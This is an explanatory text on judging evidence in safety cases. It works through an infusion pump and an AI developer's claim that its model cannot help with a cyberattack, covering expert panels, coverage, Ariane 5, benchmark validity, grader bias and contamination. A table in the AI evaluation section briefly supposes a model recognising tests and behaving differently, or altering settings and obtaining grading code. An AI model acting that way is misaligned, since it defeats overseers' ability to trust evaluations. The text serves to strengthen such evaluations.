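Asking several experts is usually better than asking one, because their high and low errors partly cancel out when their estimates are averaged. Suppose 30 in every 1,000 pumps will have a blocked tube this year, and three experts estimate 10, 25 and 60. Their errors are 20, 5 and 30, or about 18 on average, but the average of their estimates is about 32, which is wrong by only 2. If they had estimated 10, 15 and 20, the average would be wrong by 15, the same as the expected error from choosing one of them at random. Averaging reduces the expected error when the estimates fall on both sides of the true value, and otherwise leaves it the same as a random choice would.

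Rae and Alexander cite a review of experiments in which combining forecasts always improved accuracy, and the combined forecast was often more accurate than the best individual's. They found no evidence that complicated methods of combining experts' opinions, such as fuzzy logic or neural networks, give more accurate risk forecasts than simple ones. They worry that the complicated methods make the result look more objective than it is.

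The way a question is asked also affects experts' answers. People who start from one number tend to stay too close to it, so it helps to ask for the highest and lowest plausible values before asking for a best estimate. Experts who agree that an event has "medium likelihood" may have quite different probabilities in mind.

Discussion has a less predictable effect than averaging. Experts can correct each other's mistakes and share information, but they can also drift towards whoever sounds most confident. Discussion works best when everybody can recognise the right answer once somebody has said it. This is often the case when looking for hazards, since everybody can see that allergies belong on the list as soon as one person mentions them. Estimating a risk is harder to settle this way because a wrong probability can sound just as convincing as a right one. So it makes sense to let people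 talk freely when they are building the hazard log, and to be much more careful about discussion when they are estimating the risks.

The Delphi method lets experts share their reasons without meeting. A facilitator asks each expert separately for an estimate and the reasons for it, then sends everyone an anonymous summary. The experts revise their estimates and the process repeats, usually until the answers stop changing much. Because the experts don't know who said what, they are more likely to take a junior engineer's objection seriously when the chief engineer disagrees. But they may still converge on the wrong answer, so their agreement is weak evidence by itself.

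In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) propose having language models act as the experts and assign probabilities to the doubts about a safety case. Their safety case is very like the AI developer's, which claims that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. They argue that outsiders can reproduce the procedure and that it may be more transparent than asking people. They say it deserves further investigation and accept that confidence is hard to quantify.

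Reproducibility is an advantage, since a regulator can't easily reassemble a panel of human experts and ask them again. But ten copies of one model are a poor substitute for ten people. They have the same training, so if one underestimates a risk, the others probably will too. Averaging their estimates won't correct an error they share, and their agreement will look like stronger evidence than it is. Models from different companies might differ more, though they learn from much of the same text. Before using a panel of models in a safety case, the developer could test it on seed questions, as Cooke's method does with people.

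### Judging whether the evidence is enough

Somebody has to decide whether the evidence in a safety case is sufficient, however much testing and analysis it includes. Nair and colleagues cite a survey of industrial practice in which expert judgement was the most common technique for assessing safety evidence. They also interviewed safety experts and found that the assessment process varied substantially between them. Experienced assessors often formed an overall opinion first and explained it only when the interviewers asked further questions.

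This may be a sign of real skill, in the way that a doctor can see that a patient is ill before knowing why. It may also mean that the assessors found reasons afterwards for an opinion they already held. Nobody can tell which from the opinion alone. Nair and colleagues therefore break the judgement down into factors such as the competence of the people who produced the evidence and the tools they used. They also let assessors say that they don't know, so an assessor who has never met the development team doesn't have to invent a grade for it. (They go on to combine the grades numerically, which raises further problems.)

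An assessor also has to be able to argue with the developer. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, list an imbalance of skills between developers and assessors among the weaknesses researchers have reported. They also find little empirical evidence about the benefits of safety cases, so the method's track record adds little credibility to approval by experienced assessors.

A review deserves weight in a safety case if the developer can give good answers to these questions:

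- Do the reviewers know this particular subject? A diabetes specialist can judge the prescribed limit, and should not be the person who approves the timing of the alarm code.
- Are they independent of the developer? Barrett and colleagues think that developers inevitably have blind spots, and recommend including outside challengers whose explicit job is to find flaws. Some AI developers now commission outside reviews of their safety cases.
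- What could they see? A reviewer who receives only a summary of the 500 attempts at the cyberattack cannot notice that the model stopped trying in 40 of them.
- Did they record their own judgements before they heard anybody else's? If they didn't, five signatures may represent one opinion.
- Did they write down their reasons? "The alarm is adequate" gives a reader nothing to check. "The alarm is adequate because only the dosing task can delay it" gives an analyst something to verify.

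Experts' reasons are especially useful when the experts disagree. Rae and Alexander want experts to describe risks more and quantify them less, and they treat disagreement as information about how uncertain everyone should be. If four reviewers accept the cyberattack claim and a fifth rejects it because the testers left out a common tool, averaging their opinions would hide the problem. A developer who knows the fifth reviewer's reason can add the tool and repeat the trials.

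### Can an AI model replace the expert?

AI models can read far more material than a human reviewer, and they are already good at finding many kinds of errors in code. Deciding whether research or evidence is good enough is harder to automate, partly because there is often no agreed answer to check the model's judgment against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers as that answer.

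Baig and colleagues had an AI model write 135 proposals for safety research and recruited ten researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher strongly preferred one proposal to the other. That researcher had to have scored the two at least two points apart and reported strong confidence after the discussion.

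Other researchers who had not taken part in that discussion agreed with the preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The other models did no better than chance.

Some of the models' mistakes would matter in a safety review. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A model with this bias might approve a safety case because it neatly addresses every heading in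 a regulator's template.

The human results are not very reassuring either. Before discussion, researchers' preferences between proposals written for the same question agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, overall agreement was 49%. Only the preferences that researchers then held with strong confidence showed clear agreement, at 68%, and agreement was higher still when the pairs also had a large difference in score. The figure of 77% therefore describes pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because the choice seemed clear, whereas an assessor of a safety case must also judge the difficult claims.

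Transcripts of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct such mistakes. But more careful reading would not have settled the 23% of disagreements that came from different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would work in new situations, or the 21% that came from different views of what makes a proposal valuable.

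Researchers can also agree without being accurate. If each pair has a right answer, and the researchers are equally accurate and make mistakes independently, 77% agreement means each of them is right about 87% of the time. If they share mistaken assumptions, they could agree just as often but be right much less often.

A commenter on the LessWrong page for *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the model used little computation and could not search the web. The objection is reasonable, especially as Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer.

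Baig and colleagues did not ask any model to review a safety case, so their results are only indirect evidence of how well a model would do it. For now, the AI developer has a much better reason to use a model to find errors than to approve evidence. If the model flags a tool that the testers left out, a person can check, and a false alarm wastes an hour or two. Checking a model's conclusion that the evidence is sufficient means doing the whole review again.

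## Whether a particular item of evidence fits the claim

Suppose the pump's engineers have chosen analysis for the dose limit and testing for the alarm. In the safety case they have to cite specific documents, such as a colleague's analysis from March and the test report from May. Hawkins and Kelly name four factors that affect whether such an item can support its claim: relevance, context and assumptions, coverage, and depth.

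| Factor | What to check | An item that passes | An item that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the item concern this claim and this version? | A review of the dose code in version 4.2, which the factory installs | A review of version 4.1, from before a programmer rewrote the rounding |
| Context and assumptions | Does the real pump meet the conditions on which the item depends? | A failure analysis that assumes the menu code cannot overwrite the alarm's memory, for a pump whose processor blocks such writes | The same analysis, for a pump whose designers switched that protection off to save power |
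| Coverage | How much of the claim did the item address? | A range analysis of the dose for every prescription the pump accepts | A range analysis for adult prescriptions only |
| Depth | Does the item reach the level of design that the claim concerns? | Static analysis of the code, for the claim that the dose routine never writes outside its own memory | Tests of the assembled pump, for the same claim |

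The failure analysis in the second row is correct for a pump with memory protection, so rereading it won't reveal the problem. Somebody has to check whether the actual pump has that protection. Hawkins and Kelly give a similar example, in which an analysis assumes robust partitioning, a barrier that stops one part of the software from interfering with another.

Evidence can be too detailed for a claim or not detailed enough. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, treats evidence at a finer level of detail as giving more assurance. Hawkins and Kelly ask only that the level of detail suit the claim. To show that a real blockage sets off the alarm in time, engineers need to test the assembled pump. A test of the alarm routine alone is at too fine a level of detail, because it leaves out the sensor and the loudspeaker.

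The factors overlap. For example, an engineer could list the review of version 4.1 under context instead of relevance without causing a problem, as long as someone noticed the version number.

### Scope and coverage

Scope is what a type of evidence could address, while coverage is what a particular item did address. Range analysis has a wide scope because it can deal with every value at once, but one that analyses only adult prescriptions does not cover children. Testing usually has a narrow scope, but eight tests completely cover the start-up check with three switches.

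The engineers can close the gap in the range analysis by entering the children's prescriptions and running the tool again. But doing so cannot show that the specification gives the limit in the right unit, because the tool does not check that.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with a list of model abilities and tendencies based on the EU's AI Act. Of the coverage relevant to the Act, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% the reliability of performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Researchers can write tests for these abilities, but good scores on the existing questions are no evidence about whether a model has them.

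### Why two halves need not make a whole

Suppose the engineers list eight causes of a late or missing alarm and have two items of evidence, each of which addresses four:

| Cause | Timing analysis | Bench tests |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor reports the blockage late | No | Yes |
| The alarm code takes too long | Yes | Yes |
| The dosing task interrupts the alarm code | Yes | Yes |
| An open menu holds the alarm back | Yes | No |
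| A low battery slows the processor | Yes | No |
| The loudspeaker fails to start | No | Yes |
| The clock overflows after 49.7 days | No | No |
| The alarm code does not restart after a crash | No | No |

Each item covers four of the eight causes, or 50%. Because two causes appear in both columns, the two items together cover 4 + 4 − 2 = 6 causes, or 75%. Two items that each cover half the causes can together cover anything from 50%, if they address the same causes, to 100%, if they have none in common. Weaver and colleagues make the same point and conclude that engineers need a complete list of the relevant parts before they count.

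Different checks can flag many of the same runs. Huang applied several checks to 456 recorded runs of an AI agent that helps telephone customers. A check on the outcome flagged 231 runs and a check against written rules flagged 338, but 178 runs failed both, so together the two checks flagged 391. Two further methods flagged 117 and 183 runs, but added only ten and six new ones. Huang does not count the 49 unflagged runs as evidence of compliance, since they may contain problems that none of the methods tests for.

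A percentage is also a poor summary of what is missing. "75% covered" gives all eight causes equal weight, although the clock might be the most likely to harm somebody. Naming the two unexamined causes is more useful.

### Counting causes or counting code

The table of causes follows Weaver and colleagues' advice to measure coverage over the parts of the system that could cause the hazard. Testers more often measure how much of the code their tests execute. For the most critical aircraft software, DO-178B requires a demanding form of code coverage called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

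Suppose the pump's alarm should sound if the tube is blocked and either the sound is on or the pressure is dangerously high. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

- Start with a blocked tube, the sound on and normal pressure. The alarm sounds.
- Clear the tube and change nothing else. The alarm stays silent, so the blockage matters.
- Block the tube again and turn the sound off. The alarm stays silent, so the sound setting matters.
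- Raise the pressure to a dangerous level with the sound still off. The alarm sounds, so the pressure matters.

Weaver and colleagues object that such targets are not stated in terms of hazards. A team can pass these four tests and reach 100% MC/DC for the whole program without learning whether the pump still runs the alarm code after a crash. To rule out a missing alarm, they would check whether any path through the program skips the alarm function and whether the processor's schedule could leave it out.

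But a list of causes contains only what the engineers thought of, and measuring code coverage can lead them to things they overlooked. Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, tested about 6,000 lines of software that controls a scientific satellite's orientation. They first wrote tests from the specification, then used coverage tools to find code that those tests had not fully exercised. Most of that code handled errors. For example, nobody had simulated a fault in the link to the sensors, so the code that handled one had never run. The tests they added to reach MC/DC found important errors that the specification-based tests could not detect, including some that tests written for a less demanding coverage target would have missed. MC/DC testing took about 40% of the total testing time.

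This evidence comes from one program, and Dupuy and Leveson say it cannot settle the matter. They also concede that MC/DC has no direct connection with safety requirements. They ran the tests on a workstation, not the satellite's own processor, and point out that the results therefore do not rule out errors that the compiler for that processor might introduce.

Engineers can use the list of causes to judge how much of the claim they have covered, and look at unexecuted code to find causes missing from the list. High code coverage alone gives little support to claims about the pump, because a test can execute every line of the dose routine without checking the dose. Code coverage also cannot reveal that a check was never written.

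### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Its software was practically the same as on the earlier Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

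One function in that software aligned the system before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. The function served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but the developers kept it, apparently because they did not want to change software that worked.

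The function calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the value became too large to convert. The computer then shut itself down, as its specification required. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer treated the resulting error data as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

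The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left the other three, including this one, unprotected because they believed these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of this variable on Ariane 4, though the Board found that nobody had fully analysed what values it could take after lift-off.

The tests did not expose the mistake either. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements for the inertial reference system. The supplier tested the system rigorously under environmental conditions, including some beyond those expected on Ariane 5, but never with that trajectory. Simulations of the complete flight used a software model instead of the real units, partly because the engineers considered the units already fully qualified.

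Ariane 4's flights were evidence about Ariane 4, and the failure came from using them in a new context without checking whether the old limits still held. The tests were also too narrow, since they left out the new trajectory. The Board accepted that there were valid technical reasons for omitting the real units from the simulations, but judged it a definite risk to assume that separate qualification or earlier use had validated the units.

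The project could have obtained the missing evidence. According to the Board, a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the problem, and simulations run after the accident with the actual trajectory reproduced it. The Board told the project to identify every implicit assumption about the values in its flight software, include the trajectory in specifications and test requirements, and review the test coverage of existing equipment. It also wanted suppliers to declare the operating limits of every critical device. Someone could then have compared the limit on horizontal velocity with the new rocket's flight path.

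### Tests of a different AI system

The AI developer's 500 failed attempts at the cyberattack can also be evidence about the wrong system. Suppose the final model was not ready, so the developer tested a checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training. Further training usually adds ability, so the checkpoint's failures are weak evidence that the final model will fail. A success by the checkpoint would have been much stronger evidence that the final model could succeed.

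The system's failures in testing support the claim less strongly if the testers left out a tool that customers can use, and more strongly if they added useful tools that customers cannot get.

If a model fails at a dangerous task when tested without its safeguards, it will probably also fail with them, provided they only block actions and don't help it with the task. But if the safeguards were on during the tests, the failures can't support a claim that the model would fail without them. That would matter if somebody stole the model and ran it without safeguards.

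Huang's telephone agent had a rule against restoring a line after a record had shown that the line's contract had ended. This situation arose in 32 runs, and the agent broke the rule in 30. Huang then passed the recorded actions through a gate, a program that checks each action before it takes effect, and the gate rejected all 30 restorations.

The rule therefore holds for the system with the gate, as long as every such action goes through the gate, and fails for the system without it. Huang keeps these as separate results. Nobody kept the agent running after the refusals to see what it would try next, so there is no evidence about whether the gated system follows the other 19 rules.

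### Benchmarks that stand in for an ability

Running the attack 500 times is expensive, so the developer may prefer a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring method), such as a set of multiple-choice questions about network security. A low score supports the cyberattack claim only if models that can complete the attack tend to score well. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about what it is supposed to measure.

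Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, assembled 29 experts to review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Almost all had a weakness in at least one area. Among the findings:

- 78.2% defined what they measured, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is a typical example.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
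- 12.3% took all their tasks from datasets that were readily available, and another 27.0% took some of them that way.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because when pairs of reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Still, the examples show how questions from a respectable source can mislead. A mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a model's score on its questions does not predict how well the model will handle larger numbers.

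*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 68% of the safety benchmarks in its survey use isolated, single-turn exchanges. Such benchmarks are weak evidence for claims like the developer's, because a ten-step attack depends on what the model does after something goes wrong at, say, step four, and a single answer cannot show that.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models in a similar order. For benchmarks of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations between rankings were often close to zero or negative. The scoring format was a better predictor of how similar two rankings were than the concept the benchmarks were supposed to measure.

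One bias benchmark, BBQ, asks questions such as which of two people is strong when the text says only that both go to the gym. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may pick the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ is often the only bias benchmark in recent commercial releases, so a developer could present better reasoning as lower bias. They also caution that a safety concept may have several distinct parts, in which case weak correlations need not mean the benchmarks are badly made.

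To separate the questions from the scoring, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, gave 13 open models the prompts from five safety benchmarks and scored every answer with all five benchmarks' scoring methods. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own scorer rated 97% of the answers unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer rated about 12% of the same answers unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer treats almost any answer as unsafe, whereas the JailbreakBench scorer checks for specific harmful details.

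The choice also affected how the models ranked. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places, but one model trained further on finance moved across nine positions. Changing the scorer generally made more difference than changing the prompts, although Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this result suggestive because they had only 13 models.

A developer who cites an unsafe rate of 12% has to say who or what scored the responses, and why the threshold for counting a response as unsafe suits the claim. If the claim is that a model can't carry out a particular cyberattack, a scorer that looks for specific, usable steps is more relevant than one that flags any discussion of hacking. The developer can check a multiple-choice test of this ability by giving it to models that have completed the attack, or an easier version of it, and to models that have failed. If both groups get similar scores,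 a low score is not evidence that a model can't carry out the attack.

### When an update makes evidence stale

Like a service record, a test or an analysis goes stale when the system changes, unless somebody repeats it or shows that the change could not have affected the result. One change can make some items stale and leave others usable:

| Change | Evidence that goes stale | Evidence that may still fit |
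|---|---|---|
| The pump gets a cheaper sensor | Tests of the complete alarm | Proof that the dose count stays within the limit |
| The engineers switch to a new compiler | Timing analysis of the compiled program | Review of the dose limit by a diabetes specialist |
| Doctors start prescribing the pump for children | Range analysis for adult prescriptions | Tests of how fast the alarm responds |
| The AI developer trains the model further | The 500 failed attempts | Tests showing that the network block works |
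| Customers can connect a new tool | The 500 failed attempts | Tests of the model's knowledge without tools |
| Somebody publishes a program that automates half the attack | The 500 failed attempts | Tests showing that the network block works |

In the last row, nobody has changed the AI system. The evidence goes stale because the attack has become easier.

The effects of an update are harder to isolate in a model than in the pump. If a programmer changes the wording on the pump's screen, the engineers may be able to show that the dose code is identical and that partitioning prevents the screen code from affecting it. Training can adjust numbers throughout a neural network, and nobody can yet identify the part responsible for hacking and show that the update did not change it, so the developer has to test again.

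Even a deliberately narrow edit can greatly affect a model's safety. Khan and Hadfield-Menell included three "abliterated" models in their comparisons, which people had altered to remove their tendency to refuse requests. Two ranked among the four least safe models in every comparison. A test showing that the original model refuses dangerous requests would be no evidence that the altered copy does.

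The developer can save some effort by first repeating a sample of the old tests. If the updated model reaches step eight of the attack instead of step four, the old failures are out of date and the developer needs to repeat the full set. An unchanged result is less informative, because the update may have improved the model at an approach that the sample left out.

Unfavourable evidence can also become out of date. If version 4.1 of the pump's software issued a command for an overdose in a test and a programmer then fixed the fault, that test result does not refute the claim about version 4.2. The engineers should still repeat the test on the new version, because the fix may not have worked.

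## Whether an item of evidence can be relied on

Suppose the pump's engineers have a test report that fits the alarm claim. It covers the right version of the software on an assembled pump and records 46,050 blockages without a late alarm. An opponent can still ask whether the test rig would have detected a late alarm.

Whether an item of evidence can be relied on is a question of its trustworthiness, which Hawkins and Kelly define as the confidence that the item delivers its expected capability. The engineers chose a timed test because such a test can show that the alarm is seldom late. If the timer was wrong, the test report cannot show that the alarm is seldom late, however well the report fits the claim.

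Hawkins and Kelly assume that weaknesses enter evidence as people produce it. For example, two laboratories might send identical reports even though one used a faulty timer. Engineers can't detect the fault from the reports, so they have to find out how each laboratory did the work.

The process has to include how results are handled after the test. Hawkins and colleagues list corruption of results between collection and analysis as one way testing can mislead. Somebody could also copy the wrong column of figures into the safety case months later.

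### Looking for what could have gone wrong

Hawkins and Kelly adapted their method from HAZOP (hazard and operability study), which chemical engineers developed in the 1960s to find dangers in the design of a plant. A HAZOP team takes each part of the plant and combines its purpose with a set of guidewords. For a pipe that carries cooling water, the team uses "no" and "less" to ask what would happen if no water flowed or too little did. For "as well as", they might consider dirt in the water, and for "other than", a different liquid.

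Applied to evidence, the method has four steps:

1. Draw a simple model of the process, with its people, tools, written procedure, inputs and output.
2. Apply the guidewords to each input and resource.
3. Ask how each deviation would affect the evidence, and whether the evidence would still support the claim.
4. Turn each serious deviation into a statement that the developer has to support.

For the alarm tests, the people are technicians and the tool is a rig that blocks the tube and times the alarm. The inputs are the pump and a list of test cases, each with its pass limit, and the output is the report. The model should leave out most of the detail but show any repetition. If the technicians rerun tests that look odd, for instance, they may be replacing results where the alarm was late with results where it was on time.

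Hawkins and Kelly work through the functional tests of an unnamed system. For the pump's alarm, their rows might become:

| Element | Guideword | What could have gone wrong | How a late alarm could pass | Statement to support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Less | A technician cannot tell the blockage alarm from the low-battery tone | The technician records the wrong tone as the alarm | The technicians can identify every tone |
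| People | As well as | The programmer who wrote the alarm code also tests it | The same misunderstanding affects the code and the test | The testers are independent of the programmers |
| Tools | Less | The timer starts half a second after the tube closes | A delay of 2.4 seconds appears as 1.9 | The timer is accurate enough for a two-second limit |
| Procedure | No | Nobody has written down when technicians may discard a run | Technicians discard late alarms as faults in the rig | The procedure defines which runs they may discard |
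| Procedure | Less | Technicians use a charged battery in the low-battery runs, to save time | The report lists low-battery passes that never took place | The technicians followed the procedure |
| Test cases | Other than | Somebody entered the pass limit as 20 seconds instead of 2 | The rig records late alarms as passes | The pass limits match the requirement |

The original table has no row for the system under test. Applying "other than" to the pump itself adds the useful question of whether the technicians tested a prototype with different software or a better sensor.

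The serious deviations are those that could make a false claim appear true, so the engineers should look hardest for them. If the timer started half a second too early, by contrast, the rig would report some punctual alarms as late. That would waste the engineers' time, but it would not make a dangerous pump look safe.

Hawkins and Kelly propose supporting the statements in the last column with "process evidence", such as the results of an audit. This is a form of backing evidence, since it concerns the test report and not the pump. Some process evidence is much better than the rest. A training certificate shows that a technician attended a course. A more direct check is to deliberately delay the alarm by three seconds without telling the technicians and see whether they report a failure. This tests the technicians, the timer and the pass limit together, but it would not reveal a habit of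 discarding awkward runs.

### More runs do not repair a bad test

Even on a rig that works, a pump whose alarm is late in one blockage in ten thousand has a 1% chance of getting through 46,050 blockages without a late alarm. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the rig cannot register a late alarm at all. The bad pump's chance of a clean report is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 3%.

Testing ten times as many blockages would take 320 days instead of 32 and lower this figure only to 2%, because a rig that cannot register a late alarm passes every pump. The check with the deliberate delay would help more and takes a few minutes.

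A rig that misses only some late alarms weakens the result in proportion. If it misses half of them, a test that recorded no late alarms and seemed to support a limit of one in 10,000 supports a limit of only one in 5,000.

### Checklists and guidewords

Assessors more often use checklists than guidewords. Nair and colleagues combined their interviews with 16 checklists from the aerospace, avionics, railway and defence industries, and grouped the reasons for trusting evidence under people, processes, tools, the form of the document and past use. Assessors using one railway checklist check whether the person who verifies a hazard log is different from the person who developed it. To confirm this independence, they also check whether the log names the manager the team reports to.

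Checklists preserve lessons that a new team might not think of. Nair and colleagues' checklist has separate questions about whether a tool is qualified under the relevant safety standard and whether the developer used it within the limits of that qualification. A timer that is accurate for delays of up to a second may be useless for a two-second limit, even if its certificate is valid. But some items on the checklist concern presentation, such as whether a hazard log lists hazards in order of severity, which doesn't show whether the log is correct.

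Guidewords make people think about the particular process they are examining, and the results depend on how well they do it. The two approaches can lead to similar questions. The slides *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* give four reasons why a static analysis might report no errors in code that contains some: the tools cannot detect certain errors, somebody used them incorrectly, a reviewer dismissed a real error as a false alarm, or the analysts left out some of the code. A team could have found all four by applying the guideword "less" to the tools, the people and the code.

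### An AI evaluation

The AI developer's evidence includes the 500 failed attempts at the cyberattack. Suppose it also includes 200 written requests for help with the attack, which the deployed model is supposed to refuse. Guidewords applied to these tests might produce the following table:

| Element | Guideword | What could have gone wrong | Statement to support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders | As well as | The developer, or the model itself, also grades the results | Graders with no stake in the result would reach the same grades |
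| Grading program | Less | The program records a completed attack as a failure | The program recognises completed attacks |
| Test items | As well as | The 200 requests were also in the training data | The model has not seen the requests or close copies of them |
| Model | Other than | The model recognises the test and behaves differently from how it would in use | The model behaves in the test as it would in use |
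| Test environment | Other than | The model changes the settings or obtains the grading code | The model cannot reach either |

The last two rows have no counterpart for the pump, which cannot recognise a test or interfere with the rig.

### Who grades the model

Independent graders are useful because they are less likely to share the developer's misunderstandings and have less to gain from a particular result. The second reason clearly matters in AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites research showing that outside evaluations often produce substantially lower scores than developers report, and that developers frequently use nonstandard prompts.

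Developers want those scores to be high. In a safety case based on inability, the developer wants the model to fail, so the temptation is to stop elicitation too early. A team whose model has failed 500 times has little commercial reason to spend another month on it. The published gap between developers' and outsiders' scores therefore shows that interests can affect results, but not how much they affect tests of dangerous abilities.

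Researchers have measured the bias more directly where AI models grade their own work. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) had eleven models grade one another's conversations as well as their own. A high score might mean that the graded model did well, that the grader was generous, or that the grader favoured that model. To isolate the favouritism, the researchers calculated

score − graded model's average − grader's average + overall average.

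Suppose a model gives itself 60 points, receives an average of 50 from all graders and gives an average of 55. If the overall average is 50, its favouritism towards itself is 60 − 50 − 55 + 50 = 5 points. All eleven models favoured themselves, by 2.6 points on average.

Differences in how strict the graders were mattered much more. Their average scores ranged from about 40 to 72 points, a wider spread than that between the best and worst models they graded. A developer who replaces a model's own grades with those of a single outside model removes a small bias but may introduce a larger error.

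Hiding the author's name does not solve the problem either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked anonymous answers to medical questions, and every model ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, ranked them higher than the rest of the panel did. Because the models did not know whose answers they were reading, the paper describes this as an affinity for a model's own output.

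*CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks to children, found no strong tendency for graders to be more lenient towards models from their own family. Its graders judged whether a response was acceptable, which may depend less on taste than ranking several good answers does. The developer should therefore measure favouritism on the task in question instead of assuming a figure from another task.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. In another statement, OpenAI says outside assessors give additional protection against "self-confirmation". But assessors need permission and access. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protections for outside evaluation, and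 that developers' policies often discouraged it.

A safety case can at least show which results only the developer has reported. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes labelling a score "first-party-only" if every report of it comes from the model's developer. An assessor can use the label to see where an independent check would add most, though the label does not mean that the score is wrong.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that each developer submit its scores with the settings, the statistical uncertainty and checks for contamination, and that an independent evaluator review them. Another evaluator would rerun 2% of all submissions. These reruns would cover every organisation at least once per cycle, with the rest concentrated on results close to a score that would disqualify a model. Purely random selection would be weaker because it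 would miss a developer's single flawed submission 98% of the time.

A rerun can reveal that a developer reported the wrong number or picked a lucky run, but it will not reveal a fault in the grading program if the evaluator reuses it.

### Faulty graders and familiar questions

Suppose the grading program counts an attack as successful only if the model's output contains the exact contents of a secret file. If the model obtains the file but prints it with an extra space in the middle, the program records a failure. The developer may then report 500 failed attacks when 20 of them actually succeeded.

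Inconsistent grading is common. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) argues that public benchmarks often come with their own scoring rules and improvised scripts, which make results hard to reproduce and compare. AI models used as graders also make errors of judgement. In *CAREBench*, a weighted panel of three models reached an agreement of 0.55 with human graders, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An unweighted average of the same models reached 0.50. If the human graders and the panel each classed half the responses as unacceptable, 0.55 would mean that they disagreed about more than one response in five.

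The developer can check the grading program with attacks that are known to have succeeded. If the program recognises all of 50 completed attacks, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 6% of attacks like those. The 50 have to include the different ways a model might succeed, because fifty copies of the same clean result would not reveal the problem with the extra space.

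Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Its effect depends on the claim. If the training data included a solution to the cyberattack and the model still failed, the failure would be stronger evidence of inability. For the 200 requests, contamination makes the model look safer than it is. Suppose half of them were in the training data, with refusals as the model answers, and the model refuses all of those 100 but only 80 of the others. The developer reports a refusal rate of 90%, but the rate for requests the model has not seen is 80%, so new requests get through twice as often as the report suggests.

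Outsiders often cannot rule out contamination. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its model o3's performance. This access made the score harder for others to interpret, though it does not show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems.

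Searching the training data for exact copies of a benchmark's tasks is not enough to show that a score is reliable. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a suspicion that developers choose training examples that closely resemble the tasks in SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark, with effects similar to memorisation. A search for exact copies would miss these examples, and the score would overstate how well the model handles unfamiliar programs.

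A model might also find questions easier if a model from the same company wrote them. *SemVerBench* (2026), which tests whether models understand the rules for compatible software versions, looked for this effect and found no significant advantage. GPT-4.1 had the largest advantage, at 10 points. The only significant difference was a disadvantage for Gemini, which scored 70.0% on questions from its own family and 83.9% on those from other models. But each family had written only 60 questions, too few to distinguish even a 10-point advantage from chance.

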